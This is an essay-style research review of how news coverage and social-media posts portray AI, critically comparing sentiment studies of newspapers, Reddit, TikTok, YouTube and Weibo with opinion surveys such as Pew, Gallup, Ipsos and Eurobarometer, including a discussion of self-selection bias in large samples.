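Many people who build AI believe that journalists are hostile to it. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes computer scientists who complain in private of relentlessly negative stories about "killer robots". Garvey and Maskal (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, call this belief the "Terminator Syndrome" and fear that it discourages AI researchers from talking to journalists and the public.

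They tested the claim that coverage was negative by scoring news from 1956 to 2018 with Google's sentiment analysis program, and found no support for it. This agrees with Fast and Horvitz, who used human raters. It counts against the crude version of the complaint, that the typical AI story is frightening.

A tone score can't show that coverage is fair, however. A calm article about mass unemployment may score as neutral and still frighten people. Bias also implies a departure from some standard, such as what the evidence supports or how journalists treat other new technologies, and a tone score provides neither. According to *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines*, headlines in popular American outlets became steadily more negative between 2000 and 2019. Researchers who find that AI news grew more negative over those years therefore have to show that it did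 so faster than other news.

Chuan and colleagues searched five American newspapers for "artificial intelligence" from January 2009 to September 2018, and three trained graduate students read and coded a sample of 399 articles. They report that benefits came up more often than risks, in 53% of articles against 48%. Their breakdown of the same articles gives 49% and 47%, a gap too small in a sample of this size to show that either was more common: 96 articles mentioned only benefits, 89 only risks, 99 both and 115 neither. The articles described risks more specifically than benefits, especially the risks of misuse, ethical problems and job losses.

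The sample also relies heavily on the *New York Times*, which Fast and Horvitz had already studied and which supplied two-thirds of the articles. That share uses a total of 2,211 articles, the sum of the five newspapers' counts. Chuan and colleagues print 2,485, but they seem to have counted the *Los Angeles Times* articles twice, since the difference equals that newspaper's count.

The most useful finding is that the balance of risks and benefits depends strongly on an article's subject. Of the 143 articles that were mainly about business, 51 mentioned only benefits and 15 only risks. Of the 25 that were mainly about ethics, 3 mentioned only benefits and 12 only risks. Between 2017 and 2018, the share of articles that touched on ethics rose from 8% to 27%, and articles with a negative tone became more common. Coverage can therefore become more negative without any reporter becoming more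 hostile, because editors commission fewer stories about start-ups and more about facial recognition.

People from companies appeared as sources in 65% of the articles, and scientists in 29%. *Disappointment or hype?*, which examines three leading American dailies, found their tone generally cautious but more positive in articles where only developers or vendors talked about their own tools. The positive tone in those articles comes largely from the developers or vendors, so treating it as the newspaper's opinion, or the public's, is a mistake, like reading a Kickstarter page as a review.

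### Coverage since ChatGPT

The launch of ChatGPT led to more news about AI and made it more negative, at least for a time. Researchers compared 1,682 headlines published before and after the launch in ten newspapers from the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany. There were about five times as many AI headlines afterwards. The share of positive headlines fell by about a quarter, and the share of negative ones rose by more than half.

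The same researchers built an index of "AI anxiety" from several features of the headlines. The index rose by 61% in regional newspapers such as the *Manchester Evening News* and fell by 7% in national ones such as the *Guardian*. Most research covers national newspapers, so it may have missed the part of the press with more anxious headlines.

*The coverage of AI in the news media* (Sanguinetti, 2025) reviews 55 journal articles published since 2020. Most describe coverage as positive, sometimes even promotional, with more criticism as the technology spread. But 31 of the articles include American or British media, and 23 cover only English-language outlets, so the tone may be less or more positive elsewhere.

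The broadest comparison in the review, by Ittefaq and colleagues, covers newspapers in 12 countries. According to Sanguinetti, coverage in the Global North (mostly richer Western countries) is mainly negative and focuses on regulation, ethics and jobs. Newspapers in the Global South are more positive and present AI as an innovation that can solve problems, for instance in health.

"Dominates" seems too strong a word for negative coverage in the Global North. *The guarded engagement loop* reports, from what appears to be the same comparison, that most headlines were neutral, more were negative than positive, and about 24% of those in the Global North were negative. The contrast between regions may still be real. Ittefaq and colleagues attribute it to different journalistic cultures, but richer and poorer countries also differ in which AI products they have, who sells them and how many office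 jobs are at risk. Headlines alone can't separate these causes.

Coverage also varies with outlets' politics within countries. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* analyses 7,840 American articles and finds liberal-leaning outlets more averse to AI than conservative-leaning ones, apparently because they worry more that AI will magnify social biases. The study of American headlines from 2000 to 2019 found right-leaning outlets more negative throughout that period, so the difference does not just reflect a more negative tone in liberal outlets generally. PsyPost's *Media coverage of artificial intelligence split along political lines, study finds* reports on an analysis of 584 articles in which conservative and progressive South Korean newspapers also framed AI differently.

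News coverage of self-driving cars has been more negative than coverage of AI in general. *An acceptance divergence?* sorted European Union news about them into four groups and found that negative was the most common sentiment in every one, though articles about development and mobile infrastructure were more evenly balanced than those about markets or about testing and safety. Javaheri and colleagues, by contrast, classed most news about robots as neutral. Because crashes make the news and uneventful drives don't, coverage of a machine that can kill people will look worse than its safety record.

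The most recent figures come from *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), a report by CARMA, a media-analysis firm that advises companies on public relations. It covers 6,006 articles from 45 national markets in the first half of 2026. Positive articles made up 47%, down from 57% in 2025, and negative articles made up 28%, up from 13%. Articles about AI in defence surged after the war between the United States and Iran began, and lawsuits, fake images and job losses also drew critical reports.

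The direction of the change is plausible, but its size is doubtful. Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* reports that the 2025 figures came from 12,000 articles in 37 markets, so the two samples differ in size and countries. CARMA also labels articles that are neither positive nor negative as either "factual" or "balanced". Between the two reports, one of these categories roughly halved while the other about tripled. Reporters are unlikely to have changed their habits that much in a few months, so CARMA may have drawn the line between the labels differently.

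### News compared with TikTok, YouTube and Reddit

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as We Describe It*, compared professional and amateur accounts of the use of large language models in health. They collected English-language items from December 2022 to December 2024 and used GPT-4o mini to discard off-topic ones, which left 21,773. They scored tone with LIWC, a word-counting program, on a scale where 50 is neutral.

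News had the most negative tone of the five channels, though it was close to neutral on average. TikTok and YouTube were the most positive, and Reddit had the widest spread. The median tone across all channels became more positive over the two years. Rauchfleisch and colleagues found the opposite trend in early tweets about ChatGPT, but those tweets covered every use of the chatbot and only its first two months.

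Zhou and colleagues also labelled the content. An item could have both kinds of frame or neither.

| Channel | Items | Median length (words) | Episodic frame | Thematic frame | Explains how the models generate text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 2,254 | 898 | 74.9% | 31.5% | under 3% |
| Research press releases | 634 | 742 | 63.5% | 12.7% | under 3% |
| YouTube | 3,559 | 3,228 | 42.9% | 11.6% | 31.0% |
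| TikTok | 3,272 | 228 | 61.9% | 7.1% | 0.2% |
| Reddit | 12,054 | 297 | 49.8% | 6.2% | 1.1% |

Journalists placed language models in a wider context far more often than anyone else. The length of news articles can't explain this, because YouTube transcripts are more than three times as long and included wider context about a third as often.

Length may explain more of the difference in warnings. The most frequently mentioned risk was wrong, biased or faked information, which came up in 79% of news articles, 76% of YouTube videos and 57% of press releases, but less often on TikTok and Reddit. A 900-word article has more room for caveats than a 40-second video about a recipe from ChatGPT. YouTube videos were among the most positive in tone and also among the most likely to mention risks, so a positive tone evidently doesn't mean that the speaker is ignoring the dangers. A study that reports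 only tone would miss this.

The channels also covered different uses. About 31% of Reddit posts and 27% of TikTok videos were about therapeutic support for mental health, and more than a fifth on each site were about emotional companionship. News articles focused mostly on clinical decisions such as diagnosis, though they discussed mental health too. Someone who relied on newspapers would have underestimated how many people confide in chatbots.

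These comparisons have the usual measurement problems. LIWC scores every word in a text, including those about the illness. GPT-4o mini's labels for risks had an F1 score of 0.74 on 100 hand-labelled items, which is too few to check each channel separately. Like Fast and Horvitz, Zhou and colleagues generalize from their corpus to the public, writing at one point that "public attitudes" were generally positive. But they measured the tone of articles, videos and posts, many of them by people who were selling or teaching something.

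### Does coverage change what people think?

Few researchers have tested whether news about AI affects its readers. Sanguinetti identifies this gap and reports that many of the 55 articles also mention it, and Chuan and colleagues state that they do not assume a causal link. According to agenda-setting theory, the news influences which subjects people think about more than what they conclude. If the theory is right, the number of articles about AI and jobs may matter more than their tone.

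Experiments provide the clearest evidence that coverage can change opinions. Bingaman et al. (2021) showed Americans one sentence presenting AI as either a means of social progress or a danger, along with various images. Support for developing AI was 59% after the hopeful sentence, 55% after the alarming one and 58% with neither. The differences are small, but one sentence is a weak stimulus.

In May 2024, researchers tested how news articles affect attitudes toward AI, using a sample of about 3,000 people matched to the American population. Some read a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI, others read a parallel article on its risks, and a control group read only a definition of AI. Everyone then rated AI's likely effect on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life from 1 to 7. Compared with the control group, the article on benefits raised the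 average rating by 0.4 points and the article on risks lowered it by 0.8. The article on risks also increased support for regulation, while the article on benefits did not reduce it.

The experiment probably overstates the effect of an ordinary article. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, whereas real readers skim. They applied that rule only to people who were given an article, so the groups no longer differed by chance alone. They also measured opinions within minutes, and no participant saw both sides. In daily life, people read hopeful and alarming stories in the same week, and they choose newspapers partly because they already agree with them. In survey experiments on government use of AI in Belgium, people's existing attitudes had more influence than the framed information.

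Evidence from outside the laboratory is thinner and mixed. Worry about losing control of AI rose together in the *Times* and on Reddit, but CARMA found that the press and the public diverged. In its survey of 19 countries, the share of people who named trust as their strongest feeling about AI rose from 28% in 2025 to 33% in 2026, while trust expressed in news coverage fell from 35% to 26%. In CARMA's report, Sanchis suggests that people's own use of AI now shapes their views more than headlines do, but also links the rise in trust to news stories that present AI as a "trusted partner". The survey did not record what respondents had read, so it can't show which explanation is right.

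Public attitudes may also influence news coverage, since editors watch what their readers click on and complain about. Or a single event may affect both. When a chatbot gives dangerous advice, reporters write about it, and users who have had similar answers lose confidence whether or not they see the article. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to question the same people several times and record which stories they saw in between. An archive of articles shows what was published and when, but not who read it.

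## Text measures set beside opinion surveys

Researchers can check a text measure against a representative survey, but the comparison is fair only if both cover the same dates, countries and question. They also need to know who wrote the text, because most platform users write little or nothing.

### Who uses the platforms and who writes on them

In 2025, 84% of American adults used YouTube, 37% used TikTok and 26% used Reddit, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025*. The Dallas Express reports that 21% used X, based on the same survey. In a separate Pew survey, 10% of adults said they visited X every day.

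Social media users differ from the general population, and the differences vary by site. About four in ten graduates use Reddit, compared with 15% of adults with no education beyond high school. Men are more likely than women to use Reddit and X, and women are more likely to use TikTok. Roughly half of adults under 30 open TikTok daily, compared with 5% of those aged 65 or over.

The political makeup of a platform's users also changes over time. In 2023, 26% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans used Twitter, now X. Two years later, 19% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans did. Republicans are the political group most likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). The change in X's users could therefore make its posts more favorable to AI even if no one's opinion changed.

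Most posts also come from a minority of users. In 2021, Pew found that the most active quarter of American adults on Twitter wrote 97% of the tweets by American adults. In 2024, it found that the most active quarter on TikTok had posted 98% of the public videos.

Suppose 100 people write about AI on a site. Ninety post once each, and 36 of those posts are negative. The other ten post 20 times each, eight of them always negatively and two never. Then 196 of the 290 posts (68%) are negative, but only 44 of the 100 people wrote negative posts. Averaging each person's posts first, as Miyazaki and colleagues did for tweets, would give 44%, but it would still leave out everyone who never posted.

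Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein (2025), in *When Algorithms Meet Artists*, cite a finding that about 47% of the accounts in activist discussions on Twitter were bots, and that contact with them distorted the tone of what people wrote. Wass and colleagues cite estimates of 9% to 15% for all active accounts. Activist topics probably attract more bots, and detection programs differ, so researchers can't apply either figure to posts about AI.

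AI-written posts are harder to spot because they can look like ordinary opinions. In 2025, it emerged that researchers at the University of Zurich had posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum without telling its users. People also ask chatbots to polish their own posts, so a sentiment program that scores a person's opinion is partly scoring the chatbot's wording.

### What a million posters are worth

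In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data* (2018), the statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed that how much we can learn from a large but self-selected sample depends on two numbers. These are f, the share of the population in the sample, and ρ (rho), the correlation across the population between being in the sample and holding the opinion. If people who dislike AI are slightly more likely to post about it, ρ is slightly above zero for the opinion "I dislike AI".

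If σ is the standard deviation of the opinion in the population, the error in the sample's average is:

error = ρ × √((1 - f) / f) × σ

The typical error of a random sample of n people is σ/√n. Setting the two equal gives the size of the random sample that would do equally well:

n = f / (1 - f) × 1/ρ²

Rauchfleisch and colleagues collected tweets about ChatGPT from 1.6 million users around the world. If they were all American adults, they would be a fraction f = 0.0062 of about 260 million people. If the correlation ρ between posting and disliking AI were only 0.01, the posters would estimate the share of adults who dislike AI about as accurately as a random sample of n = 0.0062 × 1/0.01², or about 62 people. If half of all adults disliked AI, about 56% of the posters would.

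Collecting more posts hardly helps. With twice as many posters, the sample would be worth about 125 random respondents instead of 62. With the original number of posters but a ρ of 0.02 instead of 0.01, it would be worth about 15. Meng applied the formula to polls before the 2016 American presidential election, which had about 2.3 million respondents in all. He estimated a ρ of about -0.005 for support for Donald Trump, which made those respondents worth about 400 random ones.

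The formula also applies to surveys, because people who refuse to take part may think differently from those who agree. To keep ρ as close to zero as possible, Pew recruits its panel by drawing random home addresses and weights the answers by age, education, party and other traits. Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points for a survey of 3,488 adults, about the same as for 3,000 random respondents. That margin covers only chance, so any remaining difference between those who answered and those who refused would add further error.

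### Tweets against polls on politics and the economy

Early comparisons of text measures with surveys were encouraging. O'Connor and colleagues (2010), in *From Tweets to Polls*, counted positive and negative words in tweets from 2008 and 2009. The ratio of positive to negative words in tweets containing "jobs", averaged over 15 days, correlated at about 0.73 with Gallup's index of consumer confidence. The ratio for tweets containing "obama" correlated about as strongly with polls of the president's approval in 2009.

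The same paper, however, found almost no correlation between the tone of tweets about Obama and the 2008 election polls. The number of tweets about his opponent, John McCain, rose and fell with Obama's support, perhaps because interest in the whole election was growing. Obama's approval fell for most of 2009, so any measure that also fell that year would have appeared to track it. When Conrad, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues later followed the "jobs" tweets over a longer period, the link with consumer confidence broke down.

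In 2013, Pew compared the reaction on Twitter to eight political events with its own polls:

| Event | Twitter | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Court ruling for same-sex marriage in California, 2012 | 46% positive, 8% negative | 33% pleased, 44% disappointed or angry |
| First presidential debate, 2012 | 59% favoured Obama, 40% Romney | 20% said Obama did better, 66% Romney |
| Obama's re-election, 2012 | 77% positive, 23% negative | 52% happy, 45% unhappy |

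Twitter responses leaned liberal in all three cases, but the reaction to Obama's second inaugural address was more negative on Twitter than in the poll. Because the gap changed direction, researchers could not correct for it by subtracting a constant. At the time, only 3% of adults said they regularly or sometimes tweeted or retweeted news.

In these comparisons, Twitter users and poll respondents were reacting to the same event in the same week, an advantage that studies of AI usually lack, but the results still disagreed.

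### Europeans' falling regard for robots

The best survey record of attitudes to robots is the European Commission's Eurobarometer. The share of EU citizens with a positive view of robots fell from 70% in 2012 to 64% in 2014. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites 61% for 2017, but that figure covers robots and AI together, so part of the drop from 2014 may come from adding AI to the wording.

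Gnambs and Appel's *Are robots becoming unpopular?* (2019) analysed all three surveys. According to Innovation Toronto's *Are people more reserved about robots than they were five years ago?*, the paper covered 80,396 respondents in total and found that people rated robots more negatively in 2017 than in 2012. Scepticism grew most clearly about robots at work, though people still rated these more favourably than surgical robots or self-driving cars.

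The text studies are hard to compare with the fall in the surveys. Only the tweets in Abbonato's study cover several European countries in the same years, and many of them were about other technologies. The tweets Javaheri and colleagues studied date from 2018, after the last of the three surveys, and their analysis of earlier news and Kickstarter pages measures which robots got attention, not whether people approved of them.

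Fast and Horvitz came closest to the survey result, although they studied an American newspaper. Worries about AI's effect on work grew in its coverage, much as scepticism about robots at work grew among Europeans, but the coverage stayed optimistic overall.

Approval measured from posts can also be higher than in the population because of who posts. Robohub reports that in 2014, 82% of Europeans who had experience of robots viewed them positively, compared with 60% of those who hadn't. If 80% of a robot forum's members had used a robot, and members' views were typical of people with the same experience, 78% of the forum would be positive, compared with 64% of the population. According to the University of Würzburg, blue-collar workers had more negative attitudes than office workers. If Reddit has too many graduates in Europe, as it does in the United States, it also has too few of the people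 who are warier of robots.

Surveys are also biased toward positive answers. *Affective Attitudes Toward Robots at Work* notes that respondents tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, and that people interviewed face to face give answers they think are acceptable. The Eurobarometer figures may therefore overstate how much Europeans like robots. This bias alone can't explain the fall unless it weakened over the five years.

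### AI in posts and polls since 2022

The table shows the latest survey results on AI. Ipsos is a market research company.

| Survey | Question | Favourable | Unfavourable | Both equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, US, June 2026 | Feelings about the increased use of AI in daily life | 9% more excited | 52% more concerned | 37% |
| Gallup, US, 2026 | Whether AI does more good or harm | 9% more good | 39% more harm | 52% |
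| Ipsos, US, 2025 | Whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 42% | 41% | not an option |

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2025 Ipsos result that 59% of people in 30 countries see more benefits than drawbacks in AI. Pew collected the report's figures on American experts in 2024.

Set beside these surveys, most of the text studies look too cheerful:

| Text | Favourable | Unfavourable | Nearest American survey result |
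|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets about ChatGPT, to February 2023 | 31% | 18% | December 2022: 15% more excited, 38% more concerned |
| Posts on X about AI and health, 2023 | 65% | 9% | August 2024: 44% expected a positive effect on medical care |
| Reddit posts about generative AI, to June 2025 | 31% trust | 26% distrust | 2023 to 2025: 10–11% more excited, 50–52% more concerned |
| Reddit posts about one AI product, to December 2025 | 20% | 38% | as above |

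The questions don't match, so none of these is a true conflict. Someone can enjoy ChatGPT and still worry about the growing use of AI in daily life. The tweets also came from all over the world, while Pew surveyed only Americans. Attitudes also vary by subject. In the 2024 survey, 44% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, but only 21% expected this for the economy. Comparing the health posts with the survey question on medical care therefore narrows the gap, and the many posts by companies and health organisations may explain some of what remains.

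Trends are more useful to compare than levels, since a constant bias would not change a trend. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. On Reddit, Pessianzadeh and colleagues found rising trust in mid-2023, when the survey figure had just jumped. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that negative posts about OpenAI rose from 27% to 46% between late 2022 and late 2025, though most of the rise in the survey had come by 2023.

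Reddit's younger users may explain part of the second difference. Among adults under 30, concern kept rising, from 29% in 2022 to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026. That increase is close to the one for posts about OpenAI, but the similarity may be a coincidence, because posts about Anthropic became more positive over the same years.

A correction for age that works one year can fail later, because the gap between age groups changes. In 2021, 31% of adults under 30 and 43% of those 65 or over were more concerned than excited about AI, so a site full of young people would have seemed friendlier to AI than the country as a whole. By 2026, the figures were 55% and 59%, and the same site would have seemed much like the country.

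The surveys also disagree about the trend. In Gallup's polls, the share of people who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. In Pew's surveys, the share of people who were concerned barely changed. A text measure that showed attitudes improving until 2025 and then worsening would therefore match Gallup's results but not Pew's.

### What people picture when a pollster says "AI"

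Ipsos found Americans almost evenly divided about AI in 2025, while Pew found five times as many concerned as excited. Second Raven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, tried to explain the difference. The company asked 500 American adults the Ipsos question on 30 October 2025, then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking of when they answered. Most had pictured tools such as ChatGPT, but others had thought of search engines, fitness trackers or something futuristic.

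People who considered AI's effects on society were less positive about it than those who thought only about its effects on individuals. Among those who thought only about individuals, 62% said AI had more benefits than drawbacks and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who considered society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. This may help explain why trust ranked first on Reddit, where people mostly based their posts on personal experience.

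Second Raven sells this kind of interview, so it has an interest in finding fault with ordinary polls. It also doesn't discuss the gap between its own result and that of Ipsos. Among its respondents, 50% agreed with the Ipsos statement and 20% disagreed, compared with 42% and 41% in the Ipsos survey. The wording was the same, so the difference must come from the respondents, the answer options or the months between the two surveys.

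Defining AI for respondents may not help much. Kelley and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in 2019 and deliberately left the term undefined. In an earlier pilot, people gave similar answers to later questions with or without a definition. A definition can tell people what counts as AI without changing which example they think of.

The answer options matter too. Pew lets people say they feel equally concerned and excited, and 37% did so in 2026. Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness in separate questions. In its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), about as many people say AI makes them excited as say it makes them nervous, and often they are the same people. Sentiment scores also capture mixed feelings poorly, but a survey can at least ask about each feeling separately.

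The framing of a survey question can favour one answer. Ipsos (2026) reports from a 21-country survey for Google that people prefer using AI to advance science and medicine over protecting the industries it affects. Few people would oppose better medicine, and the question doesn't measure whether respondents expect AI to provide it.

Broad questions can also hide differences between uses. *Beyond Positive Response Rates* reports a later Eurobarometer in which 43% of EU citizens were positive and 50% negative about using AI to gather extra information on job applicants. A person might object to this use but approve of an AI system that checks X-rays. Corpora that mix many uses of AI can hide the same differences.

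The questions about jobs are more alike, and so are the answers. In 2026, 79% of Americans told Gallup that AI would reduce the number of jobs over ten years, and 71% told Pew there would be fewer over 20 years. Pew's figure may be lower partly because respondents could say they were not sure, as 14% did.

### Studies that hold both kinds of evidence

A researcher who has posts and survey answers on the same subject can compare them directly. Three studies come close to this.

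Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, surveyed 934 people in December 2025 and analysed posts on Weibo from January 2023 to September 2024. From the survey they built a ten-question scale with three kinds of trust:

- Instrumental trust is confidence that the tools work and meet the user's needs.
- Relational trust is the belief that the tools can show care and understand emotions.
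- Transparency-grounded trust depends on explanations and sources.

A classifier and then a language model filtered 595,403 posts down to 152,485 about AI's effects on society. Work and productivity was the largest topic, at 37%. The stance of a post depended heavily on its subject. Posts were negative 83% of the time when they were about misinformation and deepfakes, and 64% of the time when they were about privacy. Posts about emotional interaction with AI were positive 27% of the time, one of the highest shares.

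Privacy and misinformation were prominent on Weibo but are missing from the trust scale. The survey clearly showed relational trust, which was a minor subject on Weibo. Lai and colleagues reasonably conclude that what people discuss most is not necessarily what their trust depends on.

The study's design produced part of that difference. None of the researchers' 14 initial questions covered privacy, so the survey could not have found that it matters to trust. From the Weibo data, they discarded tutorials, product news and posts that did not discuss social consequences, which probably removed many people's everyday judgments of whether the tools work. The survey respondents were also young and well educated, with an average age of 29 and two-thirds holding a degree.

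The transparency questions ask whether people would trust AI more if it explained itself or gave sources. Someone who distrusts AI completely could agree strongly and get a higher overall trust score.

Lai and colleagues handled changes over time better than most text studies. They estimated how stance would have changed if the mix of search terms and topics had stayed the same. With that mix held constant, the negative share rose by 0.3 percentage points in 20 months, which is indistinguishable from no change. Over the same months, the share of discussion about work and productivity fell by 8.3 points, while the share about education rose by 6.6. The adjustment removes the effect of changes in subject but not of changes in who was posting. The survey took place more than a year after the last post, so it can't confirm that attitudes were stable.

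Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein compared answers from an existing survey of 252 practising American artists with 125 documents on AI and art from 2013 to 2025, including news articles, podcasts, research papers and legal filings.

Of the 252 artists surveyed, about 61% agreed that AI art models threaten art workers, 46% agreed that the models are a positive development, and 55 artists agreed with both. Artists who had used the models were nearly three times as likely to hold both views (30% against 11%). Artists look less uniformly hostile in these answers than in the tweets that Miyazaki and colleagues analysed. However, only six of the artists surveyed were illustrators, the group whose tweets were the most negative, so the survey can't confirm or refute that result.

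To compare the survey with the documents, the researchers turned each survey answer into a sentence such as "I agree that AI art models are a threat to art workers". A program then sorted these sentences, along with passages from the documents, by meaning into 20 topics. Two topics received 95% of the artists' sentences, and 15 topics, which contain 58% of the public discussion, received none. The researchers conclude that public discussion of artists leaves out their concerns.

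The method exaggerates this. Sentences made from a few templates resemble one another, so they would cluster even if artists' views were diverse. "Agree", "disagree" and "unsure" answers about whether AI is useful all landed in the same topic, so the map evidently sorts sentences by subject and hardly by opinion. The researchers checked for the effect of style by using short sentences from the documents, and the separation remained. They also mapped 38 comments that artists had written in their own words, and 84% landed in the same region as the template sentences. This is more convincing, but the sample is small.

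The documents also came from the first page of Google results and excluded Reddit and X. The study therefore compares artists' views with pages that Google ranks highly, and it can't show whether social media represents those views better.

The third study, *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025), compared the views of 330 American adults with those of 100 people *Time* magazine had named influential in AI. The adults were matched to the population by age, sex, ethnicity and politics. The second group's views came from the magazine's published interviews, so they had also reached the study through journalists.

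Job loss was the most common theme among both the public and the influencers. After that, the public wrote most about better medicine and other services, and the influencers about privacy. Among the influencers, those under 38, academics and non-billionaires had priorities closest to the public's.

That last result comes from an exercise in which participants decided how to spend money by choosing between pairs of hopes and fears. All 40 items came from the influencers, so participants could not vote for any other worry. They had also read at least five influencers' views before voting.

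The participants also rated their own fear and hope from 0 to 10. Moreira and colleagues report an average hopefulness of 0.8 on a scale from -10 to 10 and call this optimism. They write that they subtracted fear from hope, but their formula subtracts hope from fear. If the formula is right, the average participant was slightly more fearful than hopeful, which would fit Pew's results better.

### Is online hostility to AI a loud minority?

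The evidence supports the claim that few people write hostile posts about AI, but not the claim that few people share the feelings behind them. People who defend AI sometimes dismiss online anger about it as the work of a loud minority, which could mean either claim.

Few Reddit users post in forums devoted to opposing, defending or debating AI. Zhang and colleagues counted 4,712 posts across 21 such forums in January 2026. About 68 million American adults use Reddit, if Pew's 26% still holds. Even if a different American adult wrote each post, only about one in 14,000 of those users would have posted that month.

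More than half of American adults are more concerned than excited about AI, and 71% expect it to reduce the number of jobs. Enthusiasts are a much better example of a loud minority than people who are concerned. Only 9% of Americans are more excited than concerned, yet videos embracing AI outnumbered those resisting it by three to one in the collection by Andy Hall's team.

People can be concerned about AI without being hostile to it, though. Gallup found that 52% of Americans think AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and many worried people evidently use it. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that Americans were using chatbots more than ever. These surveys didn't ask whether people would boycott a game with AI art or insult someone who had used an image generator. The people who would could well be a minority.

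The answer also depends on the country. Ipsos finds that people in Asia and Latin America are more likely to see benefits than drawbacks, so the claim may hold in both senses there.

A public consultation also mixes loud voices with common views. Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026), in *Dream Machine*, report that Britain's consultation on copyright and AI received 11,514 responses. Among respondents who used its online portal, 88% wanted AI companies to license copyrighted work in all cases. Respondents chose to take part, so the 88% can't be applied to all British artists. In a survey by the software company Adobe, 86% of 16,000 creators in eight countries said they used generative AI. Adobe sells such tools, but both figures can be roughly right, because someone can use AI and still want AI companies to pay for training data.

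To test the claim properly, researchers would survey a representative sample about AI and, with permission, collect the same people's posts. They could then see whether people who post about AI are more hostile to it than those who don't, and whether the most frequent posters are the most hostile.

### What surveys miss

Pew asks its question about concern and excitement roughly once a year. In late August 2024, posts about deepfakes surged on Weibo within days, and Lai and colleagues could measure how the surge changed the mix of topics. An annual survey would miss such an event unless it happened to run that week, in which case its results would make a brief reaction look like a lasting change.

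Posts also contain reasons that a pollster might not think to offer. A survey that listed only job losses, privacy and safety as possible worries would have missed the complaint that companies had trained image tools on artists' work without asking. Surveys can also collect reasons if they let people answer in their own words. Kelley and colleagues sorted such answers into 92 categories, from "useful" to "AI takes over". But those people had been asked about their feelings, and most would probably not have raised the subject themselves.

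Text measures can also pick up new terms before surveys do. People were calling AI-made content "slop" on forums before pollsters could have known to ask about it, and survey questions that use unfamiliar terms get poor answers.

Text measures may have their largest advantage over surveys in studying small groups. If one adult in 1,000 were an illustrator, Pew's sample of 3,488 would contain three or four of them. Miyazaki and colleagues could compare 30 occupations because they started with more than a million accounts. Owners of the robot Vector used Reddit to mourn the loss of its servers, but a national survey would include too few of them to be useful. For a group like that, reading what its members wrote is often the only affordable way to learn what they think, though it misses those who post little or nothing.
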